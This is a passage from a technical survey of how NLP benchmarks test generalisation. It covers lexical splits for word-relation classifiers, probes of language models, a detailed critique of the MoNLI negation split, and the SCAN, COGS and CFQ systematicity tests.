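Later work found that the choice of wrong pairs matters at least as much as the split. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on the differences between word vectors for nine relations, such as part to whole and present to past tense. When they added an equal number of random word pairs to the test data, precision for the part-to-whole relation was only 0.13, because the classifier accepted pairs such as "series" and "radio".

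They then added two kinds of wrong pairs to the training data: correct pairs in reverse order, and correct pairs whose second word they had swapped for the second word of another pair. Adding the second kind amounts to training on the mismatch test. Precision for part and whole rose to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84.

Vylomova and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate training and test vocabularies. They added random pairs to the test set, up to five times the number of original pairs. The precision of the ordinary classifiers dropped quickly as more random pairs were added. Classifiers trained with the extra wrong pairs lost only a little precision, but their recall was much lower. Their classifiers used a kernel that includes x·y. Linear classifiers could not have learned to reject the mismatched pairs, for the reason given above.

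*Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* provides a check on that reasoning. One of its datasets, ROOT09, already contains mismatched pairs as negative examples. On a random split of ROOT09, the best linear classifier without products of coordinates scored an F1 of 65.9 out of 100, slightly below the 68.5 achieved with the vector of y alone. Adding the products of matching coordinates of x and y, which sum to x·y, raised the score to 84.6. On this dataset, a classifier that ignores x is therefore at a disadvantage even on a random split.

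The same paper also gives scores for domain-disjoint splits, which hold out whole topics. On BLESS, which has 17 topics, the best linear classifier without products scored 83.8 on a random split, 70.6 on a lexical split and 69.9 on a domain-disjoint split. A classifier given only the vector of y scored 70.9 on the domain-disjoint split. This stricter split therefore did no more than the lexical one to make the classifier compare the two words. This is partly because the classifiers had to choose among six relations, some of which can be guessed from y's part of speech. If y is a verb, for example, the relation is probably that between a thing and an event. Adding products raised the domain-disjoint score to 77.0, so comparing the words did help.

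On another dataset, K&H+N, scores on the domain-disjoint split fell below 50, and many methods put every pair into the same class. K&H+N has only three topics, each with a very different mix of relations, and the low scores probably reflect this imbalance more than memorisation.

### The case for random splits

Shwartz and colleagues accepted the lexical split as a test but found a flaw in the original version. Levy and colleagues had taken their validation set from the training side, so it contained words the model had seen in training. Choosing a model's settings by its score on such a set favours settings that help it memorise, and the model then does worse on the test set than it could have. The validation set therefore needs words that appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

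They also defended keeping the random split as their main one. A program that extends a word database will mostly process new pairs in which at least one word is familiar. If "animal" has often been a hypernym before, that is useful evidence that it is one again, and the program should use it. They doubted that pairs of two unfamiliar words are common enough in practice to justify training on so much less data.

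This seems right as an argument about usefulness. But a high score still doesn't show that a classifier knows the relation, because the classifier that never saw x was using the same prior evidence about "animal". *HyperLex* accepts both points and publishes both splits.

Shwartz and colleagues also had evidence that a lexical split can lower scores for reasons other than lost memorisation. Their program, HypeNET, combined word vectors with the phrases that connect two words in Wikipedia, and its F1 fell from 0.901 on the random split to 0.700 on the lexical one. It learned specific patterns on the random split, such as "X is a Y published", which suits magazines, but for such cases on the lexical split it learned only the general pattern "X is Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". They attributed the lower score to this over-generalisation.

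The vocabulary was not the only change. The training set also shrank from 49,475 pairs to 20,335, and the test set was a different collection of pairs. The change of test set matters, as the results for SLQS suggest. This method uses the contexts in which words occur to predict which one is more general. Only a couple of its settings were tuned on the data, so it had almost no opportunity to memorise words, yet its F1 fell from 0.589 to 0.464. The best classifier that used only word vectors lost less, at 11 points.

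The random and lexical test sets of *HyperLex* also differ in more than their word overlap with the training data. A simple measure based on word frequency, with no training on the dataset, scored 0.299 on the random test set and 0.199 on the lexical one, while a measure based on WordNet scored 0.212 on the random set and 0.261 on the lexical one. Verb pairs make up 17% of the random test set and 26% of the lexical one. The gap between the two splits is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. Comparisons within one split, such as the y-only control and the mismatch test, are much safer.

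*HyperLex* gives examples of memorisation. People rated how far x is a type of y on a scale from 0 to 10, and gave "plant" and "animal" 0.13. A linear model trained on ratings of other pairs gave this pair 6.95, almost as much as the 7.14 it gave "mammal" and "animal". It also gave "rib" and "animal" 6.94.

The best model of 2018 included the missing term, a product of the two words' vectors. *Scoring Lexical Entailment with a Supervised Directional Similarity Network* (Rei, Gerz and Vulić, 2018) describes a network that uses each word's vector to filter the other, then multiplies the two filtered vectors coordinate by coordinate. Its ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.692 on the random split of *HyperLex* and 0.544 on the lexical split, where 1 would mean the same order. The previous best results were 0.539 and 0.453.

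The network that scored 0.544 had first trained on about 145,000 extra pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. Rei and colleagues describe no step that removed the test words from these pairs, so some may have appeared in training. Without the extra pairs, the scores were 0.671 and 0.495. Rei and colleagues also left the extra pairs out when they tested on Shwartz and colleagues' dataset, where F1 was 90.7 out of 100 on the random split and 84.2 on the lexical one. That gap is 6.5 points, compared with HypeNET's 20. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the smaller gap to the multiplication alone, but the result fits the idea that comparing the two words carries over to new vocabulary better than scoring them separately.

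### Lexical splits with current language models

Researchers now apply lexical splits mostly to the internal vectors of language models. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify a relation between words from those vectors, using different words for training and testing. Cao and colleagues describe an early result from Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who tested BERT for hypernymy. The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was absent from its training data, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were absent.

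Cao and colleagues use a stricter version of the split. They separate lemmas, the dictionary forms of words, so that "leg" can't be in the training set while "legs" is in the test set. For each relation their probe computes

score(x, y) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ,

where the weights W are what it learns. Every coordinate of x can interact with every coordinate of y. If W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is exactly x·y, and an asymmetric W can give (dog, animal) and (animal, dog) different scores. The probe therefore doesn't have the flaw of the linear classifiers of 2015.

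Cao and colleagues subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors, to remove what a probe can get from label frequencies. The corrected scores were still modest, and no real relation reached 0.30 in any model. Hypernymy scored 0.25 in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.12 in fastText, an older method with one fixed vector per word. They also checked how often the probe labelled a pair correctly in both orders, as hypernym one way round and hyponym the other. The best corrected score on that test was 0.18.

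Diera and Scherp (2026) got a much better result from the same family of models with a similar split in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. Their probe classified word pairs as synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms or unrelated, where guessing gives 20%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it identified 66% of hypernym pairs on average across the layers and 75% at the best layer. In Pythia-70M, which is less than a hundredth of the size, it identified 54% at the best layer.

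The two scores aren't directly comparable, since Diera and Scherp used balanced classes and report plain accuracy. Another difference relates to the missing term. Cao and colleagues took x and y from different sentences, so only the probe could compare them. Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", so the language model could process one word in the context of the other before the probe was applied. Their probe was linear, but its input was not two separate word vectors. Plausibly, the relation is hard to recover from two words' vectors taken separately, and a language model computes much of it when it processes the words together. In both studies the unrelated pairs are random, like "dog" and "table", and recombined pairs like (banana, animal) would make a harder test.

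Keeping the training words out of the test set can make little difference to the results of fine-tuned language models. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which often gives inconsistent answers about hypernyms. For example, it may output "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, yet assign a low probability to "mammal" as the ending of "A poodle is a kind of". Fine-tuning the model to make the two kinds of answer agree raised the correlation between them from 76.4 to 94.2 (out of 100) on a random split, and from 75.9 to 93.3 on a split with no shared words.

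These figures measure whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. But even before fine-tuning, the model gave a correct pair a higher score than an incorrect one about 97% of the time on the random split. The classifiers of 2015 had to learn what a hypernym is from the training pairs, while Gemma had learned most of this in pretraining and only needed to apply it consistently.

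Researchers have also applied the idea to whole sentences. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) describes 32,000 sentence-inference examples built around grammatical constructions, which are sentence patterns with a meaning of their own. For each construction, no verb in the test set appears in the training or validation set. The training and validation sets can still share verbs, which is the weakness that Shwartz and colleagues found in the original lexical split. The rule applies within each construction, so a test verb may still appear in training as part of a different one. A split of sentences has to specify which word it holds out and in which position, and the rest of the sentence can stay the same.

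## The disjoint-substitution split for entailment under negation

The MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI) dataset extends the lexical split from word pairs to whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues held words out only in the position where premise and hypothesis differ, and only in sentences with "not". They wanted a test that a model could pass only by working out how the two words are related and then reversing the answer because of the negation. After fine-tuning, all four models passed, including one that has no information about word order.

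### Changing one word in a familiar sentence

The sentences are constructed much like those in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018), which took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word in each, for instance turning a man with a saxophone into a man with an electric guitar. Because every new word also occurred in the training set, neither unfamiliar vocabulary nor unusual grammar could explain a model's failures.

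The 8,193 resulting examples are easy for people, whose estimated accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on the ordinary SNLI test set. Three networks trained on SNLI scored 84.7% to 87.9% on the ordinary test set but only 51.9% to 65.6% on the new one. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet got 85.8%.

Glockner and colleagues then sorted the test examples by how often the same two words had occurred, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis, in training examples with the label "contradiction". ESIM, a network that aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis, gave these results:

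| Training examples with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

The imaginary pair table would behave in roughly this way. Word frequency may explain part of the trend, since pairs that recur often tend to consist of common words. ESIM got 96.1% of the examples about colours right and 3.3% of those about planets, which SNLI captions seldom mention. Still, a network that had learned what makes two words incompatible should not need five examples of each pair.

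This test set can't show whether a model understands the direction of entailment, because 7,164 of its examples are contradictions and only 47 are neutral. A contradiction between "saxophone" and "guitar" holds whichever comes first. MoNLI uses pairs for which the answer depends on the order.

### Building MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues made the examples by hand, as follows:

1. Pick a premise or hypothesis at random from the SNLI training set.
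2. Choose a noun in it and look up the noun's hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet.
3. Keep those that occur in the SNLI training data and that leave a grammatical, coherent sentence.
4. Turn each substitution into two examples, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with it as the hypothesis.

One of the original sentences is "The three children are not holding plants". WordNet lists "flowers" under "plants", so the edited sentence is "The three children are not holding flowers". The original entails the edited sentence, and the reverse is neutral.

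The dataset has 2,678 examples, made from 1,339 pairs of sentences. In 1,202 examples, called NMoNLI, the noun is in the scope of "not". The other 1,476, called PMoNLI, have no such negation. Each pair of sentences gives one entailment example and one neutral example, so both parts have equal numbers of each label.

The examples are spread very unevenly over the original sentences, because some nouns have dozens of hyponyms and each one that fits adds two examples. The released data contain about 190 examples made from "There is not a single person walking in the city", with "person" replaced by "sculptor", "ambassador", "gambler" and many other words.

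### Scores before fine-tuning

Geiger and colleagues first used MoNLI to test CBOW, BiLSTM, ESIM and BERT models trained only on SNLI. CBOW (continuous bag of words) adds up the word vectors of each sentence, which loses the word order. BiLSTM processes each sentence word by word in both directions. CBOW, BiLSTM and ESIM start from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, while BERT has its own pretraining.

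| Model | SNLI test set | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% |
| BiLSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% |

BERT's 2.2% is far worse than guessing and close to the expected score for a model that handles the nouns well but ignores the "not". Such a model gets a negated example wrong whenever it would have got the plain version right, so with 94.4% on plain sentences, it should score about 100 − 94.4 = 5.6% on negated ones.

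ESIM's two scores add up to 126, so ignoring "not" can't account for all its answers. The comparison is rough, because the two parts of MoNLI use different sentences and because a model trained on SNLI can also answer "contradiction", which is wrong in both parts. But Geiger and colleagues' general conclusion, that these models treat negated sentences much like plain ones, fits BERT far better than it fits ESIM.

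The models may have failed because they lacked suitable training examples, not because they are incapable of learning about negation. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both premise and hypothesis. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the scores, but the researchers note that even those examples may not require this kind of reasoning. They had to supply examples that required it to find out what the models could learn.

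### Holding out families of words

They fine-tuned the models on some of the negated examples and tested them on the others. The split puts 1,002 examples in the training set and 200 in the test set. In the paper's list, the training examples come under 27 head words, including "person", "instrument", "food", "boat" and "horse". The test examples come under six:

| Head word | dog | building | ball | car | mammal | animal |
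|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 88 | 64 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

These words are the hypernyms in their pairs, although the list labels them hyponyms. In the released test data, the 88 examples under "dog" pair it with breeds such as "pug" and "collie". "Dog" is the more specific word in eight other examples, which the list counts under "mammal" and "animal".

The paper describes the substituted words in the training and test sets as disjoint, which should apply to the specific words as well as the head words, but the released data contain at least one exception. "Opera" appears in the training set as a kind of music, in an example about a man not listening to an opera, and in the test set as a kind of building, in an example about a person not sitting inside one. The word occurs in only two test examples, so it can change a score by at most one percentage point.

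A lexical split that assigns single words at random loses about half of the pairs. This split keeps all 1,202 negated examples, with 1,002 for training and 200 for testing. That is possible because nearly every word belongs to only one family around a head word ("opera" belongs to two), so whole families can go to one side. Keeping every example leaves very few families in the test set, and the paper doesn't explain why these families were chosen.

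For the test to be fair, the models must have had a chance to learn everything they need. All the test words appear in their SNLI training data, and the fine-tuning examples show "not" reversing the entailment between other nouns. Geiger and colleagues take the high scores on plain sentences as evidence that the models have already learned how the words are related. The new step is applying the reversal to nouns that have never occurred as substituted words under "not".

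Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage what a model learned before. To check for this, the researchers used a method called inoculation by fine-tuning. They trained each model further on different small amounts of the negated data, searched for the best training settings for each amount, and measured accuracy on both SNLI and the negated examples. They report the version with the highest average of the two accuracies.

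### Scores after fine-tuning

They also trained ESIM and BERT on the negated examples alone, without SNLI, and then repeated this without any pretraining, so that the models could learn about words only from the 1,002 examples.

| Model | Pretrained on | Trained on SNLI first | SNLI afterwards | Held-out negated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | GloVe | yes | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM | GloVe | yes | 74.6% | 93.5% |
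| ESIM | GloVe | yes | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | BERT's own text | yes | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| ESIM | GloVe | no | – | 98.0% |
| BERT | BERT's own text | no | – | 96.7% |
| ESIM | nothing | no | – | 35.5% |
| BERT | nothing | no | – | 62.3% |

All six models with pretraining scored 90% or more on nouns they had not seen in this role during fine-tuning. A lookup table of training pairs would have scored about 50%, so memorising pairs can't explain these results. The two models without pretraining failed, as expected if models have to learn the relation between "dog" and "pug" outside the fine-tuning data.

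BERT alone kept its accuracy on SNLI, which dropped by 0.3 points. ESIM lost 31 points, CBOW 13 and BiLSTM 7.

Geiger and colleagues infer that the models had learned to compute the relation between the substituted words. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the results suggest "general theories of lexical entailment and negation". When they discuss the scores, however, they call the evidence weak, because no formal result links success on such a task to any particular structure inside a model. They therefore also examined BERT's internal vectors.

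Their caution applies to every behavioural test. There are also more specific reasons to doubt this one. They follow from the paper's tables and the released examples, though the paper mostly does not discuss them.

### "Not" in every example

The paper sets out a short procedure that solves all of MoNLI. It finds the relation r between the two nouns, checks whether the sentence contains "not", and then answers

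- reverse(r), if "not" is present;
- r, if it is absent.

Every example in the fine-tuning and test data contains "not", so a procedure that always returned reverse(r) would give the same answers on all 1,202 examples as one that first checked for negation. MoNLI as a whole is balanced so that neither the nouns nor the negation alone determines the label, but in the negated part used here, the nouns are enough to determine it.

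This matters most for the models that were not trained on SNLI. ESIM got the highest score in the table, 98.0%, but it never trained on inferences between sentences without "not", so it could not learn what difference the word makes. It needed only to learn that a general noun in the premise and a specific one in the hypothesis go with "entailment". Its score is therefore no evidence that it learned negation, though it may be good evidence of what it learned about nouns.

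For the models trained on SNLI first, the SNLI score afterwards is an indirect check on whether they started reversing noun entailments everywhere. A BERT model that did so would fail to infer that dogs running in a field are animals outdoors, and SNLI contains many inferences of that sort. BERT's SNLI score fell by 0.3 points, a net loss of about 30 of the 9,824 test examples, which is strong evidence that it did not start reversing noun entailments everywhere.

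A model could still use a narrower shortcut by learning to reverse the relation whenever the premise and hypothesis are nearly identical, without checking for "not". In MoNLI, the two sentences differ by only one noun. SNLI captions usually differ much more, so the model's SNLI score would barely drop.

A model that used this shortcut would get nearly all of the plain sentences in MoNLI wrong, so testing on them would expose it. Geiger and colleagues used only negated examples for this task because the models already did well on the plain ones before fine-tuning, but their table has no score for the plain ones afterwards. They write that BERT achieves the right behaviour on MoNLI as a whole, so they may have checked. A firmer design would fine-tune on both plain and negated examples, keep the test nouns out of both training sets, and report the two test scores separately.

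The drops in the other models' SNLI scores look like a sign of indiscriminate reversal, but something simpler could cause them. The negated examples have only two labels, so a model may stop answering "contradiction". In the counts that Glockner and colleagues give for the SNLI test set, contradictions make up 3,236 of 9,815 examples, or 33%. If ESIM had lost that answer and kept its 87.9% accuracy on the remaining 67%, it would have scored

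0.67 × 87.9 ≈ 59%,

close to the 56.9% it got. A breakdown by label would tell whether ESIM had forgotten an answer or had turned hypernyms upside down. The overall score can't.

Even a model that checks for "not" may only be checking whether the word is present. In "There is a man not wearing a hat", "hat" is in the scope of the negation but "man" is not. The sentence therefore entails the more general "There is a person not wearing a hat", just as it would without the negation. The paper's procedure would get this example wrong because it looks for "not" anywhere in the sentence. It can still solve MoNLI because no example in the dataset replaces a noun outside the scope of a "not" elsewhere in the sentence. MoNLI therefore tests a rule about whether a sentence contains "not", which is simpler than the linguistic rule about its scope.

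### One noun may be enough

CBOW's 95.5% is the hardest score to square with a general theory of negation, because of what the model has to work with. It represents the premise by the sum of its word vectors, and the hypothesis likewise. The two sentences share all their words but one, so when the network subtracts one sum from the other, everything else cancels:

sum(premise) − sum(hypothesis) = v(wₚ) − v(wₕ),

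where v(wₚ) and v(wₕ) are the vectors of the two substituted nouns. (An occasional change from "a" to "an" adds a little noise.) The "not" cancels too.

What remains is a comparison of two nouns, and it doesn't have to be a subtle one. Suppose there is a direction u in the space of word vectors along which general nouns tend to lie further out than specific ones. Then the model can answer "entailment" whenever

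u · v(wₚ) > u · v(wₕ).

This is the word scorer again, and MoNLI has no unrelated pairs that would expose it.

CBOW's earlier scores also suggest that it did something like this. If fine-tuning had only taught it to reverse relations it already knew, its accuracy should have ended up near the 64.6% it scored on plain sentences, but it rose to 95.5%. Some of its earlier errors may have been answers of "contradiction", which fine-tuning would have corrected. But more likely, CBOW used the 1,002 examples, with the help of GloVe, to learn a new way to tell general nouns from specific ones.

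A model could get 196 of the 200 test examples right, or 98.0%, by looking only at the noun in the hypothesis. It would answer "neutral" if that noun is one of the six head words and "entailment" otherwise. For example, when the hypothesis is about a building, the premise is about a chapel or a hotel, so "neutral" is correct. When the hypothesis is about a chapel, the premise is about a building, so "entailment" is correct. The rule fails only on the four examples with "mammal" or "animal" in the premise and "dog" in the hypothesis.

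A model doesn't have the list of head words for the test set, so it would have to use the words' vectors to distinguish category words ("dog", "building", "ball" and "car") from specific ones ("collie", "chapel", "handball" and "taxi"). The classifiers that Levy and colleagues tested did much the same with word pairs. Some MoNLI words, such as "house" and "school", would be difficult because they are specific here but could easily be categories elsewhere.

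A control like theirs would be easy to run, since it requires only fine-tuning the models on the hypotheses, without the premises, and testing them the same way on the same split. Geiger and colleagues do not report one. If a model scored above 90% without seeing the premise, its score on the full examples would not be evidence that it compares the two nouns.

The eight examples that pair "dog" with "mammal" or "animal" are especially useful because "dog" is the specific noun in them and the general noun in most of the test set. To get both kinds of example right, a model has to compare "dog" with the other noun rather than always treat it the same way. Eight examples are too few to support a conclusion, but a new test set could include many chains such as "poodle", "dog", "mammal", "animal", with every middle word used as both the specific and the general noun.

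### Six sentences

The 200 test examples in the released data come from only six original sentences: one about a man who does not own a dog, one about a girl who will not get a stuffed dog, one about a person with a newspaper who is not inside a building, two about balls, and one about a man who is not steering a car. The sentence about the building accounts for 64 of the examples. Ignoring order, the examples contain 71 different pairs of nouns.

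A model is likely to get examples that share a head word either all right or all wrong. If it treats "building" as a specific noun, that one mistake may make it get all 64 examples with that head word wrong, which would lower its score by 32 points.

In an extreme case, a model would get either all or none of the examples under each head word right, with an independent 50% chance for each word. To score at least 90% on the 200 examples, it could make no more than 20 errors. "Car", "mammal" and "animal" have exactly 20 examples between them, so the model would only need to be right about "dog", "building" and "ball", which would happen one time in eight. With 200 independent guesses, a score of at least 90% would practically never happen.

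Real models will be somewhere between the two. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent examples that a clustered sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (Σnᵢ²/n − 1) · ρ),

where n is the total, nᵢ is the number of examples under each head word, and ρ is the correlation between two answers under the same head word. For this test set Σnᵢ²/n is 64. If ρ is only 0.1, the 200 examples are worth about 27, and a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If ρ is 1, they are worth about three.

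The paper doesn't give the results for each head word, so ρ is unknown, but the results for the models without pretraining suggest that it isn't small. ESIM scored 35.5%, and 200 independent guesses would score that far below 50% less than once in ten thousand tries. Without pretraining, the vector for "building" is still the random one it started with, and it is the same in all 64 examples, so the network is likely to repeat the same right or wrong answer in many of them.

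The same effect could explain the 62.3% that BERT scores without pretraining. Geiger and colleagues take that score as a sign of artifacts in the dataset. They may be right, but with so few families in the test set, a score of 62% or 35% can also come from good or bad luck with one or two words. Several runs from different starting weights would help to tell these explanations apart, since a real artifact should move the score in the same direction each time.

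Even so, the pretrained models are unlikely to have passed by luck, since all six scored at least 90%, with two different kinds of pretraining. But they were all tested on the same six head words, and if "dog", "building" and "ball" happen to be easy to recognise as categories, every model's score would be higher as a result. The small differences between their scores, such as 93.5% against 96.2%, mean very little. Testing on each family in turn would make much better use of the data, because the two sets have 33 head words between them. Related families such as "man", "adult" and "person" would have to stay together, so there would be fewer than 33 rounds, but they would cover far more variety than a single round does.

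### Choosing a model by its test score

Geiger and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its average accuracy on the SNLI test set and the negated test set. The reported scores are therefore the best of several attempts on the same examples and are probably somewhat too high. The appendix mentions a validation set whose words are also absent from training, as Shwartz and colleagues had recommended for word pairs. But the training and test examples in the paper's list add up to all 1,202, which leaves none for a separate validation set.

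This can't have raised a score from 50% to 95%, but it does affect comparisons. BERT's 90.0% is the lowest of the four main results, but that doesn't show that BERT learned the task less well than a bag of words. The selection used the average of two scores, so it could have rejected a version of BERT that scored higher on negated sentences but lower on SNLI. When BERT's SNLI score didn't matter, it reached 96.7%.

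## Splits that hold out combinations, positions, lengths and structures

MoNLI uses the same kinds of sentence in training and test but changes the words. Most other tests of systematicity do roughly the reverse, keeping the words and holding out some of the ways of using them, such as "jump" together with "twice", or a long phrase at the start of a sentence. Like the disjoint-substitution split, they change p(x), how often each input appears, but not the rule that determines the right answer.

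Many of them also require a whole sequence as the answer and count it as wrong if even one symbol is wrong. Guessing scores 50% on MoNLI but almost 0% on a sequence of twenty actions. A model can still assemble a correct sequence from memorised pieces, so it matters a great deal which pieces the training set contains.

### Familiar words in new positions

SCAN is a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) used SCAN to train recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. They tried 180 designs, with five runs of each and no pretraining.

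On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. The best all-round network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. Short commands recur so often inside longer ones that a network might do well on this split by memorising phrases.

Lake and Baroni's best-known split holds out nearly all uses of one verb. In the training set, "jump" appears only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in every kind of command. The test set contains the longer commands with "jump". A learner that stores "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" as separate entries has no entry for "jump twice", so it cannot look up the answer. To make sure the networks knew the verb, Lake and Baroni made the "jump" command about 10% of training presentations. The best network still got only 1.2% of the test commands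 right.

They then did the same with "turn left", and the best network got 90.3%. The difference seems to arise because LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network sees it in many sequences, while JUMP appears in the answer to only one command. Two splits built the same way can therefore give scores 89 points apart, so anyone who holds out a word has to check whether its output appears in other training answers.

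Even the 90% score did not come from a simple rule. In a typical run, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 commands it got wrong joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

The failure with "jump" looks like the "zork" problem that Niklasson and van Gelder described, in which a learner can't use a word properly without knowing what sort of word it is. The network's vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its vector for "look", but the nearest neighbour of "jump", which was "run", had a similarity of only 0.15. Lake and Baroni accept that a lone "jump" may be too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer commands with the verb to the training set. With 8 of these the network got 38.3% of the rest right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and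 with 32 it got 88.4%. The network did generalise, but someone who had grasped "twice" as a rule would hardly need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb.

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the same idea closer to ordinary English. A model has to turn a sentence into a formula for its meaning. Apart from a mark for "the", the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" is

cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄).

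The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero. The formula describes an eating event, x₂, whose agent (the one who acts) is the hedgehog and whose theme (the thing acted on) is the cake.

In training, "hedgehog" appears once, as a subject. At test it is an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog", sometimes in an embedded clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog". This comes close to testing Hadley's strong systematicity. A model cannot pass by learning each word separately for each role, which is the shortcut that worried Phillips.

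COGS has 21 cases of this sort, with 1,000 test sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of them as lexical, meaning that the sentence structure is familiar from training but the word has not appeared in it. Another lexical case gives a verb in the active voice in training ("The crocodile blessed William") and in the passive at test ("A muffin was blessed"). These lexical cases are easy to confuse with the lexical split for word pairs, where the test words are absent from the training set, whereas "hedgehog" does appear in the COGS training set, but in a different position.

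Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a Transformer. All three scored between 96% and 99% on test sentences like those in training, but averaged between 16% and 35% on the 21 cases. Runs of the same design differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples, yet their scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. Increasing the number of examples for each held-out word from 1 to 100 improved the lexical scores considerably, but making the Transformer five times larger did not help.

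### Longer sequences and new structures

The other three COGS cases are structural. In two of them, the training sentences nest clauses or phrases at most two deep, and the test sentences nest them three to twelve deep. "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" has a depth of three. In the third, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects at test ("The cake on the table burned").

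Scores on all three were at or near zero. A model fails the third case if it has learned only that nouns after a verb may carry such a phrase, because in English any noun may. Researchers disagree about whether the training data provide enough evidence for the general rule over the narrower one.

A model that solves every lexical case in COGS and no structural one scores 18/21, or 86%. A model with an overall score in the low eighties may therefore have failed on every new structure, so it's worth checking the lexical and structural scores separately.

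The notation used in COGS may have caused some of the failures. Vegner and colleagues discuss a revised version, ReCOGS, which removes irrelevant symbols and loosens the tie between a word's position and its number in the formula. The meanings stay the same, yet the same kinds of model did much better on the structural cases. Results on COGS evidently depended on how the variables in the answer were numbered, which should not affect a test of how a model handles structure.

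SCAN's length split trains on all commands that take up to 22 actions and tests on those that take 24 to 48. Every word in the test commands appears in training, but a learner that has memorised whole answers has none long enough. Lake and Baroni's best network scored 20.8%. When they prevented it from stopping before the right length, its score rose to 60.2%, so much of its error came from stopping too early. On COGS, the model also ended its formula too early in 90.3% of its errors on more deeply nested sentences.

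In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) examined how much of the difficulty with longer sequences comes from their unfamiliar length and how much from long sequences being hard for any model. Their task applies nested operations to strings of symbols. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J. They trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer on inputs with up to eight operations and tested them on nine or more. The Transformer scored 50% and the other two about 30%.

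They compared these results with those of the same designs after ordinary training, which included long inputs. On inputs with the same number of operations, the Transformer did worse when it had not trained on long inputs, so unfamiliar length was part of its problem. Training on long inputs made little difference to the other two designs, because they handled inputs with many operations badly either way. The same control would suit almost any split, including the one for MoNLI, and requires only a second copy of the model, trained on data that includes the held-out kind of example.

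### New combinations of familiar parts

Choosing a verb or a length to hold out is a matter of judgement. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring how much a split holds out, then searching for the hardest split. They call the smallest parts of an example its atoms and the ways of combining them its compounds. Their illustration has two training questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and two test questions, "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets use the same verbs, names and question forms, but "who" goes with "direct" in training and with "produce" at test.

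Suppose that item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set. The overlap between the two sets is

C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α),

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have no item in common. Keysers and colleagues then define

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, computed over atoms;

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, computed over compounds.

The four questions have seven atoms: two verbs, two question forms and three names. Each makes up 1/7 of the atoms in both the training and test sets, so C₀.₅ is 7 × 1/7 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. If only the pairs of a question form and a verb count as compounds, the two sets share none, and the compound divergence is 1. The full method gives a lower figure because it also counts compounds such as "who" with "Inception", which both sets contain, and it uses weights to avoid counting overlapping compounds twice.

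The two exponents differ in how much weight they give to frequency. If two items have shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% at test, the divergence is 0.40 with an exponent of 0.5 but only 0.15 with an exponent of 0.1. With the smaller exponent, the result depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often. This suits the purpose because a model could have memorised a compound that occurs even a few times.

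Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, a collection of 239,357 questions that a model must translate into database queries. Their program moved questions between the training and test sets until the compound divergence was as large as possible, about 0.7, while the atom divergence stayed at or below 0.02. Three network architectures scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split, and between 14.9% and 18.9% on the splits that maximised compound divergence. Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11% to 22%.

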